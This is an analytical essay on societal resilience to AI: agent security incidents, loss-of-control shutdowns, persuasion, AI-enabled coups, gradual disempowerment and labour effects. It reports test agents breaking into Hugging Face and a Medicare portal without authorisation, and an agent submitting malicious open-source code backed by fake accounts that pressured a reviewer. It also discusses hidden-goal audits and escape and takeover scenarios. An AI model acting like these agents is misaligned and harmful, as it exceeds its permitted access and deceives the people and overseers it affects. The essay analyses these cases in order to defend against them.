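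Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but that together they gradually opened a path. An attacker that can make thousands of attempts with little effort needs only a few to succeed, so defenders have to notice the failures too. SANS says the early probes were individually too weak to trigger an escalation. It recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials, which agents can't easily tell from real ones. Since no employee has a reason to use a fake credential, any use of one is a strong warning. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

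AI companies' safeguards then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first gave the attack records to commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Hugging Face does not want developers to drop such safeguards. It advises other defenders to have a model ready before an attack, which a small hospital probably couldn't do without help.

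### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it read some internal program files and settings and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament in November.

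The same agent failed at one agency and succeeded at another while working on the same task. Of all the incidents, this is the closest to a controlled comparison, although the institute's security explains the difference only if the agent tried about as hard there. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated". If so, fairly ordinary security might have prevented it.

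Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the breach. OpenAI found it weeks later while reviewing old test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

### The open-source maintainer

In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and created fake people to vouch for it. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026).

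The project's defence was code review, in which a maintainer reads a proposed change before accepting it. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas with no part in the test, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), two accounts run by the agent argued with him until he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change. The agent was still able to reply to Demir's warning, so he had spotted the attack before AISI stopped the test.

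The defence held, but AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Many projects have a single volunteer and no one like Demir. Maintainers already struggling with thousands of AI-generated flaw reports will also have less time to examine a plausible stranger's code. A simple technical barrier might be to ignore endorsements from newly created accounts.

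### How long those affected waited

| Affected party | Agents' activity | Tester noticed | Tester told those affected | Wait after the activity ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, traced to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 7 days |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Open-source maintainer | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | Up to 7 days |

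The wait did little harm to Hugging Face or the maintainer, who had already discovered the attacks, but it mattered much more to Services Australia. OpenAI had recorded the breach at least 29 days before it sent the email. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

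Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address for tip-offs from the public, and security staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Services Australia would have saved a day and a half by reading the email immediately, but 83 of the 88 days between the breach and the portal's closure had passed before it arrived.

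Developers can save much more time by monitoring their agents. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that this had let it warn the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Such safety work inside the company complements resilience outside it, since a warning is useful only if the recipient acts on it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. The share that had already noticed the incidents would be a good measure of how well outsiders detect such agents.

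### Limiting what an escaped system could do

The summer's agents were far weaker than the systems MIRI fears, but Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that resilience can help even against a superintelligent system. He thinks work on loss of control has focused on prevention and neglected how to respond once it happens. His scheme mainly distinguishes scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible.

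His first form of resilience is meant to move scenarios from the impossible group to the costly one. He argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission. Power stations could have a physical shutdown that no software can block, and restarting them could require two people. He would also monitor bioengineering equipment, for much the same reason that others want to screen DNA orders.

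An AI system without a reliable method of attack would have to use uncertain ones, such as persuading people, which carry a significant risk of failure or detection. The maintainer's case partly supports this, since the agent turned to persuasion and made people suspicious. But two fake accounts were enough to make a careful student doubt himself, and a more capable system would presumably argue better.

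The plan also needs a complete list of the conditions that must hold for people to regain control. Gruetzemacher admits that compiling it would take many experts and constant revision, and that it is unclear who could manage the job. MIRI would reply that the list will omit the condition that matters most. Many of the protections might also do little unless countries adopted them worldwide, because an escaped system could operate from places that lacked them.

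Gruetzemacher hopes that strong defences would deter an AI system from trying to take control at all. The incidents provide little evidence for this. OpenAI's agents failed thousands of times at Hugging Face and carried on, since a failed attempt had almost no consequences for them. But they were trying to complete a test, so their persistence doesn't show how a system planning a takeover would weigh the risk of defeat.

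### Making an emergency shutdown survivable

The second form of resilience limits the damage people cause when they respond to an escaped system. To contain it, governments might have to cut off the infrastructure it runs on. Gruetzemacher describes three classes of response. The mildest would isolate at most a single data centre. The next could shut down whole regions of cloud computing or parts of the internet. The most severe would cut power and industrial production, probably disrupting medical care, food and water for billions of people.

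The shutdown would also have to last until someone removed the threat, because the system might otherwise resume when the power came back. Days without digital networks could break supply chains. Gruetzemacher gives no figures for this damage, but it would grow with each day of the shutdown.

Some accidents would need much less. If AI systems were reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, an automatic circuit breaker could disconnect them briefly, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices collapse. Gruetzemacher thinks such devices could be in use soon, with little political difficulty, but considers them generally unsuitable for shutting down power because a false alarm would do too much harm.

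If a shutdown costs less, a government can justify ordering one on weaker evidence. Suppose an escaped system would cause $10 trillion of damage, and a shutdown would prevent this at a cost of $1 trillion. A government that wants the lowest expected loss should order the shutdown only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threat is real. If food reserves and manual procedures cut the cost of a shutdown to $200 billion, the threshold falls to 2%. The government could then act earlier and tolerate more false alarms. This matters because, as Gruetzemacher notes, strong evidence may not arrive quickly.

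People who think the first form of resilience is hopeless still have reason to want the second, because they have to rely on something like MIRI's off switch, and a government might not dare to use it if a shutdown would do too much damage. Preparing for a shutdown doesn't require predicting what a superintelligence would do. Hospitals and food suppliers only have to be able to work without data centres for a while, and the same preparation would help them in a blackout or an ordinary cyberattack. But it would help much less against an escaped system that could spread beyond the reach of any shutdown before people noticed it.

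The summer's events included some very small shutdowns. Executives at Services Australia discussed the effects before agreeing to close the Medicare statistics portal. That decision was much easier than closing a system that pays patients' claims would have been. OpenAI began containing its agents on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack. It then found another version from that family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI controlled the computers and wanted the models off, so a government trying to stop dozens of companies at once would probably take longer.

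Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable", unlike a slowdown in AI development. That may be too optimistic. He notes that no state has acted on research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Food reserves would meet little opposition, but they would still need funding.

### A test with stronger models

Ordinary security measures determined some of the outcomes against the agents of 2026, but we can't tell from this how a much more capable system would fare. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because they exclude break-ins that neither the victim nor the tester has discovered.

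A better test would try the same defences against several generations of models. Researchers could build two copies of a typical hospital's network, sealed off from the internet. One would have the hospital's usual security, and the other would add separated networks, decoys and staff on call. Suppose today's best model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts against the first copy and five of 100 against the second. If its successor succeeded in 90 attempts against the first and six against the second, the stronger defences would be keeping up, but if it succeeded in 60 against the second, they would be a temporary help at best. The staff shouldn't know when an attack is coming, and the researchers should record how long the staff take to notice it and remove the intruder.

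Even if results stayed steady over several generations of models, the next model might still find a new way in. But results from several generations would be far better evidence than three incidents, and governments could use them to see when outside defences were starting to fail.

The second form of resilience is easier to test because the test doesn't require a dangerous AI system. A government could disconnect a cloud region for a few hours at an announced time, with hospitals and food distributors taking part, and then repeat the exercise for longer. The first attempt would probably reveal services that nobody knew depended on that region. Officials could also rehearse deciding whether to order a shutdown, with incomplete evidence and a deadline, to find out who has the authority and how long they take to use it.

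## Whether political institutions can be made robust to AI

A government that orders an emergency shutdown needs citizens who believe the order is real, and officials who would refuse to carry it out if it were unlawful. AI could weaken both. It can fill public debate with persuasion and forgeries, and it could let a small group seize or keep power without the soldiers and officials whose refusal now limits rulers. Over time, it could also make people so unimportant to the economy that governments ignore them. These threats work in different ways, so a defence against one may not work against the others.

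### Persuasion and forgery

AI can already persuade people better than professional persuaders can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI model that tried to change their minds, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

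| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well equipped to compete. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

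The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered little, since participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

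In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

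An election campaign would struggle to reproduce even the immediate effect, because it can't pay voters to sit through a 14-minute conversation. If it persuaded 5% of them to do so, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points ten months later. But a campaign could hold its conversations in the final week, before much of the effect had faded, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

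In experiments during real campaigns, chatbots have shifted voters' views by varying amounts. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the next year, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Participants in all three countries had agreed to take part in a study.

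Effects on election results are much harder to find. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received phone calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. Biden won anyway, and regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million. After that year's elections, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but said this was mainly because there was too little data on how voters had responded. By 2026, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. One of their examples is a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, but it can't establish much because it covers a single race and was produced by Convos,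 a company that sells this service. Even a real effect could be missed, since a shift of a tenth of a point in the vote would be impossible to detect in most elections, though it would change the outcome of a few very close ones.

The best-known defence against forgery is provenance, in which a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where an image or recording came from. A newspaper can use this record to prove its photograph is genuine. But a forger can leave the record out, and honest people lose it when they share a screenshot, so provenance helps only if audiences learn to distrust unsigned material. It would not have helped the people who answered the calls in New Hampshire. Labels do little against persuasion either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

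Platforms could instead make it harder to reach people, by verifying accounts or limiting how fast they can send messages. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that a speed limit could remove AI's advantage within a single conversation. But a slow AI can still hold a million conversations at once, which no team of debaters can do.

Another proposal is to have AI help citizens deliberate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports this but warns that people who let a model form their opinions may reason less well themselves, and that AI could manufacture agreement through persuasion. Its safeguards include making AI help optional, offering several options instead of a single recommendation, and having people check what the AI writes. These rules are sensible for a citizens' assembly, but they can't bind a political campaign that is trying to win.

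### Power without people who can refuse

In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this kind of protection. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but a ruler whose AI systems could do those jobs would depend on far fewer people.

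They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others use, so that an army's software would serve its developer or a foreign power. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, find weaknesses in their opponents' defences or develop weapons.

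An illegal surveillance programme is easier to keep secret when fewer people are needed to run it. Suppose it needs 1,000 staff, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the programme needs only 20 people, the chance that it stays secret rises to 82%. In practice it would probably be higher still, since 20 loyal people are easier to find than 1,000.

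Barak's version of this fear is "a country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning tireless AI inspectors working for the US tax agency. This could arrive much sooner than a robot army, because inspecting tax returns requires no combat hardware. A government with unlimited inspectors could examine every critic's finances for small mistakes while leaving its friends alone, and each inspection might be legal.

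Windows on Theory mentions this among the dangers that laws should prevent. But Barak's own research aims at "machines of faithful obedience" that have good values and do not "legislate from the bench", as judges do when they make law instead of applying it. This aim is reasonable because nobody elected the model. However, an abusive government would also want a faithfully obedient inspector. If models are not supposed to refuse, preventing abuse is left entirely to the law, which has to constrain the people who control the models.

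Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models not to help with coups. They want governments to require military AI to follow the law, and to buy it from several suppliers so that no single hidden loyalty controls all of it. They also want outsiders to oversee the leading AI projects and audit their models for secret loyalties.

A coup that relied on AI would face its own obstacles. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with most of the work, without people to check on them, and a misaligned system could use the opportunity to take power for itself. That risk may deter only careful plotters, and a coup by careless ones would be even more dangerous. Soldiers would also see that they were about to be replaced, and might resist while they still could.

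Audits are the only one of these defences with much experimental evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, was the only team that could message the model but not examine its parameters or training data. This is encouraging, but the hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the systems that scored the model during training, and nobody had tried hard to conceal it from auditors. A loyalty that appeared only when the model received a secret password might be much harder to find. The fourth team's failure also means that a government that only rents access to a model probably can't audit it properly.

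The only evidence on the other measures comes from the history of older safeguards. Courts, legislatures and civilian control of the army have prevented coups in many countries and failed in others. They evolved to govern people, who can recognise an illegal order and disobey it. Governments could require similar safeguards for police and military AI, such as records that officials can't delete and approval from several people before the system uses force or searches a whole population's data. These rules have not yet been tested against a determined ruler who controls the AI.

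### Citizens a state no longer needs

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without anyone plotting it. Governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service, and that dependence weakens if AI takes over the work. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, they may also find it harder to organise or even to notice what they are losing. Each change makes the others harder to correct. In this account, people could lose control even if every AI system did what its designers intended, so solving alignment would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

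States that come to depend on AI revenue are usually compared to states that depend on oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil rather than their citizens' labour, and so have little incentive to look after their people. It overstates this by claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway is a more useful exception, because it was already a stable democracy with capable public agencies when it found oil, and it stayed one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, strong institutions could withstand it, provided they exist before it arrives. The token tax paper similarly recommends that governments tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to do anything for citizens.

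Davidson is more worried about coups than about gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining extreme power. He guesses that the remaining versions are ten times less likely than a catastrophe from either of those causes. He also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

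The disagreement is largely about whom the AI would be aligned with. A ministry's AI might serve the ministry rather than the voters or even the minister. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how much it collects or where it goes. People who fear gradual disempowerment expect voters to end up in the same position. But British monarchs noticed that they were losing power. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II was deposed.

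In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a philosophical critique of these scenarios, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that they underestimate resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given the history of technology. He also thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by acting on a fear that it will fail. The worst disruption might therefore come from conflict over AI before the most powerful systems exist.

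He is probably right that people would resist. Whether they would win is another matter, because resistance usually works by withholding something. A strike hurts an employer who needs the workers, and a tax revolt hurts a government that needs the money. If AI supplied both, angry citizens could still march but would have less to bargain with. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next several years, while most governments still live on taxes from people who work. (How many jobs AI will replace is a separate question.)

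That also limits Davidson's suggestion of responding as problems emerge, which requires someone to notice them early. Public agencies could track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how often people overturn AI systems' decisions about benefits. They would also need staff who can tell when an AI system's advice is wrong, since an agency that can't check the advice will end up following it. Nobody has evidence that such measures would stop a slow loss of influence, but even if the theory is wrong, they would help benefits offices catch their own errors.

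### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, an AI company's attempt to supply a political safeguard itself led to a dispute with the American government. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February.

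On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion. The Trump administration also told other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. Urwin (2026) calls the supply-chain label an unprecedented move against an American company.

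The government said it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency, as S&P Global reports. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. They had some grounds for this fear. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic's managers answer to its board and shareholders, not to an elected president as the commander of an operation does.

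Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance would violate Americans' rights. A company may choose what it sells, and the department could have bought from someone else without labelling Anthropic a danger to national security. Anthropic claimed the label was punishment for speaking out.

The courts split on this. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, writing that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person",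 so the government didn't have to show bad intent. The appeals judges also disagreed with Lin about motive, attributing the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. Anthropic has challenged the ruling. As of mid-November, contractors that used its models in government work still faced legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

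The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivering it. A model's trained tendency to refuse can therefore count as a security risk. Yet Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI to have that tendency, so that it would refuse an order to storm a parliament, as a human soldier might. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. This gives developers that want military contracts good reason to deliver models that never refuse.

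The rulings concerned the label and left open how far a government should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Voters can't settle that through a supplier's terms of service. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms once, and a department that dislikes one company's limits can buy from a competitor or run an open-weight model. Terms that allow "any lawful use" protect people only as well as the law does. A law that lets an agency collect data may have seemed harmless when the agency had too few staff to read the data, but its effect changes once AI can read all of it. The remedy for both problems is for legislators to set the limits, so that they bind every supplier and department.

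### What is left for developers

Developers met the earlier tests for assigning a duty best where they cause the risk and know how to reduce it. For political institutions, they fail the test of having the right to decide. They may know better than anyone what a model can do, but no one chose them to decide how much surveillance a country should accept or which arguments voters should hear.

AI developers are also interested parties. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that started in 2025 with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. Either company may sincerely believe in its cause, but a legislature that relied on them for advice about protecting democracy would be relying on companies with a large stake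 in its decisions.

An AI company could also hold power that needs checking. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in an election use the same few models, the companies behind those models could influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Equal access for both sides wouldn't prevent this. A developer is also better placed than anyone to build a secret loyalty into a model, so its assurance that a model has none is weak evidence.

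Developers can still help without a mandate. They can ban the impersonation of candidates and covert political campaigns, publish those rules, and apply them equally to all parties. They can make their models more accurate, which matters because audiences are bad at noticing falsehoods. In the persuasion experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Developers can also publish the political positions their models refuse to argue for and, as far as secrecy laws allow, the restrictions they have agreed with governments. The Pentagon dispute became a public argument only because the two sides fell out.

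Outside researchers need access too. The persuasion study shows what a public agency can do with it. Britain's AI Security Institute funded the work, and several of its staff took part. The researchers tested models from four companies, but they couldn't measure how often people have such conversations outside a study, which probably matters more to an election than how persuasive each one is. AI companies have much of that information. They could give vetted researchers the totals without handing over the conversations, which contain personal data. The institute won't release most of its transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

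Loyalty audits require deeper access, since the team that could only send messages to the model was the one that failed. An auditor would need the model's parameters and a good part of its training data. Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor, and the choice shouldn't be left to the customer alone, because a government that wanted an obedient army would welcome a model loyal to that government.

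## Whether economic institutions can absorb the change

Governments raise much of the money for courts, auditors and election officials by taxing wages. If AI quickly took over a large share of paid work, a government could lose revenue just as more people needed its help. People disagree about whether to plan for this as part of defending society against AI or to leave it to ordinary economic policy.

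### Whether this is a matter of security

The argument for including economic institutions is that a state short of money still has to respond to cyberattacks and keep hospitals open. It will probably first cut things that voters don't notice, such as spare controllers or a hospital's security team. Ireland's health service neglected its computer security before the 2021 attack even without a collapse in tax revenue. National governments can usually borrow in a bad year, but most American states and towns have to balance their budgets, and towns run most of the country's water systems.

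The objection is that every public service depends on money, so the same reasoning would make schools, pensions and roads part of AI security too. A category that broad can't help anyone set priorities. Calling something a security issue also changes how governments behave. Political scientists use the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that the normal rules shouldn't apply. A government that treated unemployment this way might find money faster, but it might also keep unemployment data secret or treat a strike against automation as a hostile act. People should be able to argue openly about taxes and benefits, because these determine who gets what.

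A narrower test avoids most of this problem. An economic institution belongs in a resilience plan if its failure could, within months, stop a government or an operator from dealing with other harm. Payment systems meet this test because a hospital that can't pay its suppliers soon runs out of supplies. So does a benefits office that suddenly faces millions of claims. The test excludes a slow decline in hiring of young graduates, although that may matter more to them than any cyberattack. How much of economic policy the test covers therefore depends largely on how fast AI is changing employment.

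### What has happened to jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

The study found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at the firms studied grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if employment there had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap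 had been 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among older workers. It grew because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

The best evidence that AI plays a part is that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to nine points, and also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to eight, which could be due to chance. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only two in a national survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues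 therefore describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the declines.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that early-career employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that this drop had barely affected overall unemployment.

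In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind America's official unemployment figures. They compared June to August 2026 with the same months of earlier years because recent graduates' unemployment runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points but didn't change the result.

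Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to be an analyst but became a waiter counts as employed for Fairlie and Wu, but is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. The survey also has few people in each combination of age and occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect. Graduates may also be the wrong group to watch, because *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found the decline among young workers without a degree.

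### The case for blaming remote work

Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners at a distance, so remote work could make firms prefer experienced staff. Remote work is also most common in the desk jobs most exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often too small to detect. Firms and regions with more advertisements for remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively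 fewer juniors.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. The rate rose from 3.1% to 3.7%, so remote work would explain about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage-point increase. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from AI. Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release.

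Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't easily explain that, and it doesn't obviously explain why the gap kept widening in the year to June 2026, long after the switch to working from home.

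AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhat, but nobody can yet say by how much. Even the largest estimate is small for the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 were under 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations, so an 11% fall among those exposed young workers comes to roughly 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. A loss of that size is serious for the people affected, but it doesn't threaten a government's finances.

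### Insurance and retraining

Unemployment insurance would be the first program to respond to a larger shock. It replaces part of a worker's lost wages for a limited time, whatever caused the job loss. The economist Jonathan Gruber estimated in 1997 that Americans who became unemployed cut their spending on food by about 7%, and would have cut it by 22% without the insurance. By keeping up workers' spending, the insurance also supports the shops where they buy things.

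Unemployment insurance is poorly suited to the present pattern, in which firms have so far cut hiring rather than existing staff. Claimants usually need a record of past work, so someone who never gets a first job often can't claim. The system also relies on claimants finding a similar job before the payments end, which is reasonable in a recession but less so if AI has taken over the occupation.

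Retraining is meant to deal with that problem, but it works slowly. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of programmes for the unemployed. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the first year and grew over the next two or three, particularly for programmes that built skills. In the past, trainees could assume that their new skills would still be useful by then. A two-year course chosen today may prepare people for work that AI does by the time they finish, so retraining suits gradual change better than sudden change.

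### What happens to public revenue

In a hypothetical country, people earn €100 billion a year, of which €60 billion is wages and €40 billion is income from capital, such as profits and rent. The government raises €24 billion by taxing wages at 40% and €8 billion by taxing capital income at 20%, and it spends all €32 billion on public services. The table leaves out all other taxes.

| Billions of euros | Wages | Capital income | Revenue | Spending | Balance |
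|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Economy grows 12%, wages' share falls to 55%, services grow with the economy | 61.6 | 50.4 | 34.7 | 35.8 | −1.1 |
| The same growth, with spending held at today's level | 61.6 | 50.4 | 34.7 | 32 | +2.7 |
| No growth, and €10 billion of wages goes to an AI supplier abroad | 50 | 40 | 28 | 37 | −9 |

In the second row, everyone could be better off, but the budget moves into deficit because more of the country's income is taxed at the lower rate. The last row shows the kind of shock that could weaken a state. Revenue falls by €4 billion, and benefits that replace half of the lost wages cost another €5 billion. The gap equals 28% of the government's previous revenue.

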